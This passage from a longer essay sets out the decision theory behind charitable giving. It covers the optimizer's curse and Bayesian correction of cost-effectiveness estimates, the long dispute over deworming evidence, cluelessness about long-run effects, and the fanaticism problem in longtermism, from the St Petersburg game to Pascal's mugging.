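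| Donor's attitude | Bednets | Pandemic preparedness | Research project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Cautious about how the world turns out | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Cautious about the difference she makes | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

People often say they fund global health instead of preventing catastrophes because they are risk-averse. That makes sense if they want to avoid the risk that their own gifts achieve nothing. But wanting to avoid the risk that things go badly for everyone can favour preventing catastrophes, as it does here.

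Greaves and colleagues don't say that wanting to make a difference oneself is wrong, and they consider whether it might help make a person's life meaningful. A donor may also find it easier to keep giving if she is confident that her gifts have helped someone. But in the choice between the treatment and the project, the option that gives her this confidence saves ten fewer lives on average.

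## How far can estimates of expected value be trusted?

The donor who chose between the treatment and the project knew that the project had a 20 per cent chance of success. Real donors have to estimate such numbers, and their estimates contain errors. Errors in both directions don't balance out over many gifts, because donors pick the charities with the highest estimates, and a charity is more likely to have a high estimate if somebody has overestimated it.

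### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose several charities each save 200 lives per million dollars. An evaluator estimates how many lives each one saves. Her estimates are right on average, but they have a standard deviation of 50 lives, so about a third of them are wrong by more than 50. A donor then funds the charity with the highest estimate. The second column below shows how much that estimate exceeds the truth on average, using Smith and Winkler's figures as reproduced by Ben-Haim (2019) in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*.

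| Charities compared | Average overestimate, in standard deviations | Average highest estimate, in lives per $1 million | Apparent cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 200 | $5,000 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 228 | $4,400 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 243 | $4,100 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 258 | $3,900 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 277 | $3,600 |

A donor who compares ten charities expects to save a life for about $3,600 but actually pays $5,000, even though the evaluator was honest and unbiased.

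Ben-Haim gives a short proof that the same thing happens when the charities differ. The chosen charity's estimate is at least as high as the truly best charity's estimate, and its true value is no higher. The chosen charity is therefore overestimated by at least as much as the best charity, whose overestimate is zero on average.

The effect is weaker when the charities' true values are further apart. If three charities' true values are one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate is 0.54 standard deviations, and the donor picks the best charity 73 per cent of the time. If they are two standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.21 and 92 per cent. The original paper gave the overestimates as 0.22 and 0.05 because of an error in the simulation. Smith and Winkler published a correction in 2007 after a reader spotted the mistake.

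Errors distort a ranking of charities less when the charities share them. If an evaluator uses the same inflated malaria death rate for two bednet charities, both look better than they are, but their order doesn't change. Rankings are least reliable when some estimates are much rougher than others, because rough estimates are more often extremely high and so more often come first.

### How much should a surprising estimate count?

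An evaluator can correct for this by combining each estimate with a prior, which is what she would have expected before she saw the estimate. Smith and Winkler showed that a donor who does this with suitable priors before choosing will not be disappointed on average.

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky similarly criticised people who multiply a string of guesses together and fund whatever scores highest. By that method, he wrote, someone who could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit should walk on if she wildly guesses that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives.

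He compared a restaurant that has three reviews averaging five stars with one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. The website BeerAdvocate handles the same problem by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

For charities, Karnofsky assumed that both the prior and the error in the estimate follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the algebra for him. If the prior has mean m and standard deviation s, and the estimate is x with an error whose standard deviation is e, then

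adjusted value = (m/s² + x/e²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²).

The adjusted value is an average of the prior and the estimate, weighted toward the more precise of the two. Suppose a donor thinks that gifts of a certain size typically do 1 unit of good, with a standard deviation of 1. She then reads an estimate that one charity would do 10 units, with a standard error of 3. The adjusted value is (1 + 10/9) ÷ (1 + 1/9) = 1.9, so she should expect the charity to do about twice as much good as a typical one, not ten times as much. If the standard error were only 1, the adjusted value would be 5.5, and if it were 10, about 1.1.

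This adjustment can reverse a ranking. Suppose charities save 100 lives per million dollars on average, with a standard deviation of 50. A well-studied charity has an estimate of 200 with a standard error of 25, and a speculative one has an estimate of 400 with a standard error of 150. The adjusted values are 180 and 130, so a donor who maximises expected value should choose the well-studied charity, even if she doesn't mind risk.

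Toby Ord of Giving What We Can wrote in the comments that Karnofsky had shown only that people should calculate expected value properly, and that Ord's group already adjusted its estimates informally. Amodei thought this missed the practical lesson. "Expected value as a goal is fine", he replied, but explicit calculations usually mislead because they are too hard to get right.

Ord also objected to using a bell curve as the prior. A donor who starts with a normal prior of mean 1 and standard deviation 1 considers a true value of 10 practically impossible, so they must treat any estimate of 10 as mostly error. But effective altruists believe that some charities do a hundred times as much good as others. If they are right, the prior should have a long upper tail, and high estimates should be given more weight than they would be under a normal prior.

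The choice of prior can matter as much as the evidence. Another commenter, David Barry, started from a published estimate that treating schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, could save a life for $100. He assumed that only the best 5 per cent of charities treating the disease did that well. On that assumption, a typical charity saves a life for $4,500 if the best and worst differ by a factor of about 10,000, but for $260 if they differ by a factor of ten. Nobody had the data to determine which spread was right. Coverage Critic's *The optimizer’s curse wrong-way reductions* (2019) similarly objects that the Bayesian remedy replaces a hard question about one charity with a harder one about all of them.

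Karnofsky accepted that he couldn't write down his prior and said he relied partly on intuition. This makes his conclusions hard for others to check, but a donor who ignores the prior is making an assumption too, that she had no idea how much good charities do before she saw the estimate.

### One chain of reasoning or several?

Karnofsky later described a way to limit such errors without a formula. In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), he imagined a choice between a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus and one whose research makes space colonisation slightly more likely. A person using sequence thinking multiplies her best guesses in one calculation. To be safe, Karnofsky has her halve the vaccine charity's estimate twice and cut the space charity's successively by 95, 75, 80 and 95 per cent. That leaves a quarter of the vaccine charity's estimate and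 1/8,000 of the space charity's. The space charity still comes out ahead if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the vaccine charity's, which is easy to reach by counting everyone who might live on other planets.

A person using cluster thinking asks separately which charity the calculation favours, which one experts favour, which is better run, and how similar charities have done in the past. She limits how much any uncertain answer can count, however large the number attached to it. The calculation favours space research, but the other answers all favour the vaccines, so she chooses them.

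One wrong guess can badly distort the estimate for a plan with many steps. If a plan has ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of working, the plan has about an 11 per cent chance. If one of those steps really has a 1 per cent chance, the plan's chance falls to about one in 750, even if the other nine guesses are right.

Several independent arguments are more reliable than one, and Karnofsky's formula can show by how much. In the first example, one estimate of 10 with an error of 3 gave an adjusted value of 1.9. If four unrelated methods had each produced that estimate with the same error, their average would have an error of 1.5, and the adjusted value would be 3.8. If all four methods relied on the same study, the adjusted value would still be close to 1.9.

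Cluster thinking is hard to describe and to check, so people can give more weight to whichever perspectives support what they already wanted to do. Karnofsky partly acknowledged this weakness. Cluster thinking also favours conventional opinion, which would have counted against Singer's 1972 argument about the pond. Karnofsky thought sequence thinking was better for finding new ideas and for open discussion, and cluster thinking for deciding what to do.

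### The deworming dispute

The dispute among evaluators over deworming, which has lasted more than a decade, shows how large these corrections can be. In 2010 MacAskill defended the charity Deworm the World by citing a published estimate that treating worms bought a year of healthy life for $3.40. He argued that even if the quarter of its budget not spent on treatment programmes achieved nothing, the cost would be only $4.60. GiveWell checked the source the next year, found several spreadsheet errors, and put the corrected figure at about $326, far more than MacAskill's allowance for waste could cover. GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* went on to question how useful such formal estimates were in general.

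The better case for deworming comes from a trial in Busia, in western Kenya, where over 90 per cent of children had worms. In 1998 a charity divided 75 schools with more than 32,000 pupils into three groups. The first group received free drugs and health lessons from that year, the second from 1999 and the third from 2001. The economists Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer reported in 2004 that absences in treated schools fell by a quarter, but test scores did not improve. Children in nearby schools also benefited, because fewer worms were spreading.

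In 2015 two teams reanalysed the data, which Miguel and Kremer had shared. Aiken and colleagues found that, because of a coding error, the economists had counted only the nearest 12 schools when they measured effects on neighbouring schools. Correcting this and other errors cut the total effect on attendance from 7.5 percentage points to 3.9, which was no longer statistically significant. Davey and colleagues found that the evidence for better attendance depended on the method of analysis.

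In *New deworming reanalyses and Cochrane review* (2015), GiveWell accepted the coding error but argued that most of the new uncertainty came from schools three to six kilometres away. When those schools were excluded, the effect remained statistically significant. GiveWell also interpreted Davey's results as evidence that the effect was smaller, not absent.

Researchers disagreed about whether deworming everyone, infected or not, made children healthier. *A positive consequence of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a 2023 review of the debate, compares two recent pooled analyses of deworming trials. One found an average weight gain of 0.11 kilograms (range −0.01 to 0.24) and the other 0.13 kilograms (range 0.03 to 0.24). Only the first range includes zero, so people could describe nearly identical findings as "no effect" and "a significant effect".

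GiveWell cared more about how the children fared as adults. The researchers kept interviewing a sample of them, and *Twenty-year economic impacts of deworming* (Hamory, Miguel and colleagues, 2021) reported that those who had received two or three extra years of treatment consumed 14 per cent more and earned 13 per cent more per hour. The consumption result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and most of the gains went to men and to people who were older than 12 when the trial began.

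GiveWell did not believe the effect was that large, because the treatment had so little visible effect on health in the short term. Cohen writes in *GiveWell’s updated estimate of deworming and decay* that, before the trial, GiveWell would have guessed that deworming raised incomes by about 1 per cent. The trial's pooled result was about 10 per cent, and GiveWell settled on 1.4 per cent, which is 13 per cent of the measured effect. Karnofsky's formula would give this figure if the trial's error were almost five times as large as the spread of the prior, although GiveWell reached it less formally.

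The Happier Lives Institute's *Deworming and decay* criticised GiveWell for assuming that the gains from deworming lasted unchanged for 40 years. The measured effect on earnings fell from about 26 per cent ten years after treatment to 7 per cent after 15 years and 4 per cent after 20. Cohen gave even odds that this decline was real and not noise, which lowered GiveWell's estimate by another 10 per cent.

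Deworming remained a good bet because the drugs cost less than a dollar per child per year. If a child grows up to earn $1,000 a year, a 1.4 per cent gain is worth $14 a year, against a one-off cost of less than $3. But the gain might be much smaller elsewhere. GiveWell's *How thin the reed?* (2017) examines how far a result from one Kenyan district in the 1990s applies to places with fewer worms. GiveWell also worried that El Niño had made the trial's years unusual.

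A follow-up of the trial, *Intergenerational Child Mortality Impacts of Deworming* (Walker, Huang and colleagues, 2023), found that the treated pupils' own children were 22 per cent less likely to die before the age of five. Reviewers found the study generally credible but raised some concerns (Lane, 2024, *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*). If the effect is real, it could make deworming competitive with bednets. But every follow-up compares the same 75 schools, so if the treated schools happened to be in villages that would have done better anyway, that could affect all the results. Studies elsewhere are more independent. One in Uganda, described in *The Case for Mass Treatment of Intestinal Helminths in Endemic Areas*, found higher test scores seven or eight years after treatment.

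GiveWell kept recommending deworming charities throughout the argument in 2015. In August 2022 it began requiring top charities to have strong evidence as well as a high expected value. It removed four deworming programmes from the list (Green, 2022, *GiveWell drops four deworming programs*). Evidence Action, which runs Deworm the World, told supporters that the list would now emphasise "surer bets". GiveWell said it still expected to fund deworming from its other money where the estimates were good enough.

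To a donor who cares only about expected value, this looks like counting the same doubt twice, because GiveWell had already cut the measured effect by 87 per cent to account for it. GiveWell's stated reason was that most donors want confidence as well as impact. The optimizer's curse suggests a better reason, which is that programmes with weak evidence will still be overestimated more often than the others on the list if the discount is itself a rough guess.

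### Harms and credit

Careful adjustment can't fix an estimate that leaves something out. In "The Deaths of Effective Altruism", a March 2024 essay in Wired, the philosopher Leif Wenar argued that GiveWell publicises the lives its charities save without weighing them against the harm that aid can do, for example by attracting violent thieves or weakening local services. People who suffer such harm usually can't complain to the donors.

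The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied on his blog that Wenar listed harms without asking whether they were nearly as large as the benefits, and so could put readers off giving that does far more good than harm. GiveWell's charity reviews also discuss possible negative effects. For bednets, the trials counted child deaths from all causes, so any side effects that killed children in the same villages would have reduced the measured benefit.

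The trials could not detect harm done elsewhere, and the size of that harm matters. GiveWell's bednet campaign in Ituri should prevent about 2,500 deaths for $9.6 million. If it also took $2 million worth of nurses' time from clinics that would have saved one life for every $10,000, 200 lives would be lost, and the cost per life saved, net of that loss, would rise from about $3,800 to $4,200. The donor should want this in the estimate, but it wouldn't change her decision. Wenar has a stronger objection about who bears the harm, since the patients those nurses would have treated never agreed to it. Effects on how governments behave are even harder to estimate.

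Wenar also objected to telling donors that they save lives. A child protected by a net owes her life to the scientists who developed it, the workers who delivered it, the parents who hung it over her bed and whoever paid for it. If she would have died had any one of these four contributors been missing, each has a counterfactual impact of one life, and adding these impacts gives four lives saved when only one was.

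He is right that these figures don't measure praise and that people shouldn't add them together. But a donor deciding whether to give needs to know what will happen if she doesn't, and the child may well die. The figure misleads her only if the other contributors would otherwise have done something else of value. If the workers who deliver her nets would have vaccinated children that week, she has to subtract the benefit of those vaccinations.

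### Cluelessness

The harms Wenar describes happen within a few years, and researchers could in principle measure them. An act's effects over centuries may be far larger, but no one can measure them. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that this is a serious problem for anyone who judges acts by their consequences. He imagined a bandit in what is now southern Germany, a century before the birth of Christ, who spares a pregnant woman on a whim, and Adolf Hitler is one of her distant descendants. Even trivial acts can change when people meet and conceive children, and therefore who is born for the rest of history.

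Hilary Greaves answered part of this worry in a 2016 paper called "Cluelessness". Suppose someone helps an old woman across the road. This may delay a driver and lead to the birth of a future tyrant, but it is just as likely to prevent one. If each possibility has probability p and the tyrant would do harm H, the expected effect is −pH + pH = 0. That leaves the small, foreseeable benefit of getting the woman safely across. The helper can't know that helping was for the best, but can still see that it has the higher expected value. Greaves called this simple cluelessness.

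Greaves thought a harder problem, which she called complex cluelessness, arises when there are reasons to expect large effects in both directions. Saving children's lives, for example, probably changes the size of the population. In a 2014 review for GiveWell, David Roodman concluded that parents in most countries have fewer children when fewer die, which offsets much of the increase. The offset is smaller in places such as Niger and Mali, where couples do little to limit births. A larger population might strain farmland, public services and the climate, but it might also mean more workers, more inventions and more people with lives worth living. These reasons are not symmetrical, so we can't assume that they cancel out.

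Suppose the direct benefit of saving a child is 1 unit. One reasonable person thinks the population effects are worth +3 on average, and another thinks −3. The total is +4 or −2, and more evidence about bednets won't settle which is right. Doubling the number of children saved per dollar wouldn't settle it either, because it would double the harm if the second person is right.

Lenman concluded that consequences can't be the main guide to what we ought to do. A person who agrees can still give to the Against Malaria Foundation because a child in danger has a claim on her help now. But she can't use that reason to choose between funding bednets and pandemic research, so it can't replace the comparisons that effective altruists want to make.

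In a later lecture, Greaves discussed several ways others have tried to make the comparison possible. A donor can make the analysis more detailed, for instance by paying for research on birth rates, but she will always reach a point where the evidence runs out. She can make a bold best guess about the rest, which always gives her an answer, but an equally sensible person who guessed −3 instead of +3 would get the opposite one. Or she can get an answer by ignoring whatever she can't estimate, as most cost-effectiveness calculations do, but this leaves out what may be the largest part of the sum.

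Some philosophers think a person in this position should consider every probability that fits the evidence instead of settling on one. On one version of this view, she may choose any option unless another has a higher expected value on all of those probabilities. Here the expected value of giving ranges from −2 to +4 and that of keeping the money is 0, so she may do either, but she has no reason under this rule to prefer giving. On a stricter version, she should pick the option whose worst expected value is best, so she would keep the money.

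Greaves was most sympathetic to looking for acts whose long-run effects are more predictably good, such as reducing the risk of human extinction. This approach still lets a donor choose, and it focuses on the effects that matter most. But a donor can be clueless about these acts too. Research on dangerous viruses might help prevent a pandemic or help someone cause one, and no trial could show which is more likely. The estimates for such work also have the largest errors, so Karnofsky's adjustment would reduce them most.

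## Should a tiny chance of an enormous benefit decide the choice?

Suppose a donor has corrected her estimates and trusts them. She can save 900 people for certain, or take a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a trillion. The gamble has an expected value of 10⁻⁹ × 10¹² = 1,000 lives, so a risk-neutral donor takes it, and almost certainly 900 people die and no one is saved. She can't count on repeated gambles to average out, because she would have to make the same choice about 700 million times to have an even chance of winning once, and by then she would have let more than 600 billion people die.

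Most people think she should save the 900. The opposite view, fanaticism, is that for any guaranteed benefit, a tiny chance of some large enough benefit is better. Risk-neutral donors have to accept fanaticism if there is no limit to how much good an outcome can contain. People who reject expected value also have trouble avoiding it.

### A game, a mugger and a bet

The puzzle is about 300 years old. The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli learned of it from his cousin Nicolaus and discussed it in a St Petersburg journal in 1738, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes n flips, the player wins 2ⁿ units of something good, such as lives saved. The expected value is

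½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite. A risk-neutral donor should therefore give up any certain benefit, even a million lives, to play once. Yet half the time she would save only two people, and her chance of saving a million or more is about one in 500,000.

Bernoulli pointed out that an extra coin matters less to a rich player than to a poor one. This reasoning applies to money but not to a donor who counts every life equally. More practically, nobody could deliver the largest prizes. If the game can save at most the eight billion people now alive, its expected value is only about 34 lives. But a donor who also counts future generations can't set the limit so low.

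Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, imagined a mugger who has forgotten his gun asking the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promising to bring back 2,000 times its contents tomorrow. Pascal thinks the chance of that is much lower than one in 1,000, so the mugger says he has magic powers and promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has the powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to him, so the expected gain is nearly 100 days, and he hands it over. According to the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, the name and the idea came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, whose mugger threatened to kill an astronomical number of people.

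Pascal's doubt about the larger promise was reasonable. If he thinks the chance of receiving N days is one in 10N, every promise has an expected value of a tenth of a day, and he should keep his wallet. But this works only if he is certain that the chance falls that fast. If he allows one chance in 10³⁰ that the mugger can deliver any number of days, expected value favors handing over the wallet once the mugger promises far more than 10³⁰ days.

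He could also reply that refusing is as likely to bring some strange reward as paying is, so the two possibilities cancel out. In the same way, helping a woman across the road is as likely to prevent a tyrant's rise as to cause it. But the mugger has made a reward for paying slightly more likely by telling his story, and a slight difference is enough to favor paying when the stakes are so large.

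In January 2022, ten months before FTX collapsed, the economist Tyler Cowen put a similar problem to Bankman-Fried in an interview, *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (Conversations with Tyler, 2022). Bankman-Fried had just said he felt "very strongly" that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Cowen described a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance that everything disappears, and asked whether Bankman-Fried would keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried's main caveat was that the new Earth mustn't be a place people would have settled anyway. When Cowen suggested that he would end up with nothing, he answered that he might end up with "an enormously valuable existence" instead.

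Each bet has a 51 per cent chance of doubling the number of Earths and otherwise leaves none, so it multiplies the expected number by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. Ten bets in a row multiply it by about 1.22, but the chance of ending with 1,024 Earths rather than none is only about 0.12 per cent (0.51¹⁰). Planning one more bet always raises the expected number, so no planned number of bets is best by that measure. A player who never stops is certain to lose everything eventually. Someone who valued the square root of the number of Earths would refuse even the first bet, because its expected value would be 0.51 × √2, or about 0.72, compared with 1 for refusing.

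### Fifty thousand small trades

No single bet in Cowen's game is a long shot, but winning a long run of them is. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, used a similar chain to argue that the problem doesn't depend on expected value. A dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. She accepts, and he keeps offering new swaps, each time for ten times as many years with a probability only 0.1 per cent lower.

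| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 99% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 5,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ | 0.7% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks like a good one, but after 50,000 of them she will almost certainly die that night. The general argument goes like this:

1. A large enough increase in a prize always makes up for a slight fall in its probability.
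2. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
3. By the first premise, we can build a chain of prospects, each better than the last and slightly less likely to pay out.
4. By the second premise, the end of the chain is better than the beginning.

The chain can continue until the probability is as small as we like, so fanaticism follows. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must reject one of the premises. If she rejects the first, there is some trade she must refuse however much the devil adds to the prize. If she rejects the second, her preferences can be circular, and a trader could charge her for each step around the circle.

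One person could sensibly stop after ten trades and enjoy 10 billion years, because the next 90 billion might add little for them. Stopping is harder to justify when the prize is other people's lives, because each extra life belongs to someone new.

### Consistency across similar cases

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) begins with a donor who has $2,000. She can save one person from malaria for certain, or fund research into computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter, which might let blissful minds survive forever. Wilkinson allows that the chance of success might be one in 10¹⁰⁰. His intuition is that she should save the person from malaria, but he thinks people are bad at judging small probabilities. In one study, mock jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was one in 100 as when it was one in a million.

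He then tests whether the alternative is consistent. Suppose a donor thinks a one-in-a-billion chance of saving lives is never better than saving 900 people for certain, however many lives it could save. She may still think a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a quadrillion people is better than saving one person for certain. If we multiply both numbers of lives by 900, the choice is between 900 quadrillion lives at the same odds and 900 lives for certain, and she takes the certain option. The two choices differ only in scale, so it is hard to see why her answer should change.

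She can avoid this by saying that a one-in-a-billion chance is never worth giving up any certain benefit, even curing one headache. But if the probability rises from one in a billion to certainty in very small steps, there must be two neighbouring probabilities, perhaps 1 per cent and 1.0001 per cent, where no benefit at the lower one, however large, is better than any benefit at the higher one, however small. Otherwise the devil could start his chain again. So she couldn't prefer a 1 per cent chance of saving everyone on Earth to a 1.0001 per cent chance of curing one headache.

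Wilkinson thinks both results are more absurd than fanaticism. I agree about the headache case, but I find the inconsistent scale easier to accept than fanaticism, because it never requires a donor to abandon 900 people for a one-in-a-billion chance of an enormous benefit.

### What does each way out cost?

The simplest solution is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that people should do this because otherwise they will probably end up needlessly poor and near death. Nicolaus Bernoulli made a similar suggestion in a 1714 letter. Under this rule, Pascal would keep his wallet and the donor would save the 900.

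Suppose a donor ignores any outcome with a probability below one in 100,000. If a rescue mission will save between one and a million people, with every number equally likely, each outcome has a probability of one in a million. She will ignore them all, although the mission is certain to save someone. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only the very best and very worst results. Even so, a donor who follows this version won't prefer a chance of saving 10⁸⁰ lives just below her threshold to a chance of saving one life just above it. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the rule leads either to circular preferences or to verdicts much like those of a fanatic, who lets tiny chances of enormous benefits decide.

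Small risks also add up. A driver's chance of dying on one short trip is far below one in a million. If she ignores risks that small, she will never wear a seat belt, though her risk over a lifetime of driving is worth reducing. Wilkinson makes a similar reply to Monton's point that we live only once. A great many people's choices shape the world, so long shots will eventually succeed for someone. That is a good reply when the odds are one in a million, but not when they are one in 10¹⁰⁰, because there will never be enough people on Earth for the argument to hold.

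Another solution is to cap value, so that each additional life adds less and the total approaches a limit. If the limit is equivalent to a million lives, a one-in-a-billion chance of any benefit is worth at most a thousandth of a life. A square root or logarithm isn't enough, because both grow without limit and a large enough benefit can still outweigh its tiny probability.

If value has a ceiling, the value of helping people depends on how much good the universe already contains. Suppose n good lives have a value proportional to 1 − e^(−n/N), where N is 100 billion. Saving a life then matters about 8,000 times less if there have already been a trillion good lives than if there have been 100 billion. Before deciding how much effort to put into reducing extreme poverty, a donor would have to find out how well people lived in ancient Egypt and whether distant galaxies have inhabitants. Beckstead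 and Thomas add that a ceiling can also favor long shots. People in a near-perfect society whose records show a happy history should, instead of helping everyone alive, help a few people who will benefit only if historians have faked the records, because their help would still count for much only if the world had been mostly miserable.

Weighting risk, as Buchak does, doesn't prevent fanaticism. With r(p) = p², a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a trillion lives is worth a millionth of a life, so the donor saves the 900. But if the prize rises to 10²¹ lives, the gamble is worth 1,000 lives and she takes it, so risk weighting only increases the prize needed to persuade her. To refuse every such offer, she would have to give very small probabilities no weight at all, which brings back the problems with ignoring them.

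The philosopher Christian Tarsney starts from a rule that almost everyone accepts, called stochastic dominance. One option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of good and more likely to reach some level. Tarsney proposes that a choice is rational as long as it doesn't break this rule. Neither saving 900 people nor taking the gamble dominates the other, so it seems the donor may do either.

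Uncertainty about the rest of the universe complicates this, as Kosonen, in *Expected Value Fanaticism*, shows with an example that works as follows. A donor can add one happy life for certain, or take a 2 per cent chance of adding 99. A distant planet that she can't affect has a 2 per cent chance of having no happy lives, and a 1 per cent chance of each number from 1 to 98. Suppose her gamble pays off exactly when that planet is empty. The total number of happy lives then has these probabilities:

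| Total happy lives | Safe choice | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% |
| Each number from 2 to 98 | 1% | 1% |
| 99 | 1% | 2% |

The gamble differs from the safe choice only in moving 1 per cent of the probability from the worst total to the best, so it dominates.

If she is uncertain enough about how much good the universe contains, a gamble can dominate even if its outcome is unrelated to the planet. Wilkinson cites a result for one bell-shaped curve with very long tails. If the certain benefit is v and the gamble's probability is ε, a spread of v/ε is enough, as long as the prize is large. For 900 lives and odds of one in a billion, that is 900 billion lives. Tarsney argues that astronomers know so little about how many planets have life that our uncertainty is that wide. People would then often have to maximise expected value when the odds are moderate, and could more often refuse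 extreme long shots. But Wilkinson reports that Tarsney's argument covers odds as low as one in a billion, so a donor who follows it might still have to give up saving the 900 if the prize were large enough.

Wilkinson also thinks this view gives irrelevant facts too much influence. Suppose a donor must gamble only because she doesn't know how well people lived in the Indus Valley 4,000 years ago. She also knows that if she studied the subject until she was certain, she would be free to refuse no matter what she learned, so it is odd that she can't refuse now.

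### Is it better to be a fanatic?

Fanatics face problems too. A fanatic thinks the St Petersburg game is better than any particular result it could produce. Suppose she owns a slightly better version that saves one extra life. Whatever result she gets, she will then pay $100 to swap it for a new ordinary game. Kosonen points out that she can foresee this, so she will pay $50 in advance for a promise to leave her with what she has. She could have kept it for free by turning down both offers.

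The principle that we can ignore distant events we don't affect, which made a ceiling on value look strange, also leads to trouble. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) examines the arguments that depend on it, and Kosonen credits Russell with the following case. In the first option, two planets play the St Petersburg game on the same coin, so each gets 2ⁿ happy lives. In the second, another coin picks one planet to get a single happy life while the other gets 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1. Considered separately, each planet in the second option faces the ordinary game with one life removed from every prize, which is clearly worse. Yet the total is 2ⁿ⁺¹ in both options. People can keep the principle by applying it only when the distant events are unrelated to their own choice, as Wilkinson does, but it is less obvious than it first seemed.

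Infinite benefits make the problem worse. A fanatic who thinks an infinite amount of good is better than any finite amount will give up anything finite for the smallest chance of it. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants of ours who are almost certain that infinite good is impossible. They could build a utopia, but they spend nearly everything on research into infinite good, and they continue for as long as they have any doubt that it is impossible.

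Kosonen calls the debate inconclusive, and I agree, because every option has consequences most people would find absurd. The arguments do show that someone who thinks the gambling donor is obviously wrong has not yet found a good general rule against her.

### Longtermism

The dispute matters to effective altruists mainly because of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most when we choose how to help. *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a 2021 paper by Greaves and MacAskill, is the best-known argument for it. Their main estimate is that 10²⁴ people could live in the future. They assume a 0.1 per cent chance that an AI catastrophe would destroy this future, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1 per cent of that risk. This spending lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000, so a $100 gift lowers it by one in a trillion. On average, the gift does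 as much good as saving a trillion lives (10²⁴ × 10⁻¹²). Even if only 10¹⁴ people could ever live, it would be worth 100 lives.

Someone who gives $100 on these grounds is paying for a one-in-a-trillion chance. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that rejecting fanaticism is one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail, though they suspect that avoiding fanaticism has drawbacks that are too serious. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub uses the same reasoning to ask a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. He doesn't need to claim magical powers, because any everyday act has some minuscule chance of affecting the future of humanity.

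The philosopher David Thorstad attacks the estimate of the future instead of the use of expected value. His 2023 paper *High Risk, Low Reward* starts from a simple model in which every century that people survive is worth v and every century has the same risk r of extinction. If people get through this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is v/r. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of getting through it by f × r. The gain is therefore

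f × r × v/r = f × v.

The risk cancels out, so even removing all of this century's danger is worth only as much as one more century. To get astronomical figures, longtermists have to assume that the risk will soon fall sharply and stay low. If it fell to one in 10,000 per century, the future after this century would be worth as much as 10,000 centuries. Some longtermists expect such a fall, for instance because people might settle other planets, but Thorstad thinks the evidence is weak.

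His model greatly lowers Greaves and MacAskill's estimate. Suppose a century contains 10 billion lives. If $1 billion prevents 1 per cent of the risk, it saves 100 million lives at $10 each. A $100 gift is then worth ten lives instead of a trillion, which is still 400 times better than bednets at $4,000 a life. But if the money prevents only a four-hundredth as much risk, the gift does only as much good as bednets, and nobody can measure how much risk it prevents.

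Many effective altruists say they don't rely on tiny probabilities. Toby Ord, for example, has put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. The EA Forum's page on Pascal's mugging compares work on such risks to voting. Suppose a vote has a one-in-10-million chance of deciding an election, and the better government would be worth $100 to each of 300 million people. The vote has an expected value of $3,000, and few people would call the voter a fanatic.

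But the comparison only works if many people acting together could probably succeed. Enough votes are certain to decide an election, and enough work on vaccines and early warning would probably stop some pandemics. If everyone in the world paid Pascal's mugger, he would still almost certainly have no magic. An individual donor's chance of preventing a pandemic may be as small as Pascal's chance of being paid, but it is part of the large chance that many donors have together. According to a summary, Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* argues that longtermism can survive even if people ignore tiny probabilities.

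If the risks are as large as Ord believes, donors can justify working on them without counting future generations. A 1 per cent chance that a pandemic or an AI system will kill all eight billion people this century would mean 80 million expected deaths. If $1 billion prevents 1 per cent of them, it saves an expected 800,000 lives at $1,250 each, which is cheaper than bednets. But both percentages are guesses. If either is ten times too high, the cost rises to $12,500 a life, and bednets do more good.

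## What does tractability mean, and how is it measured?

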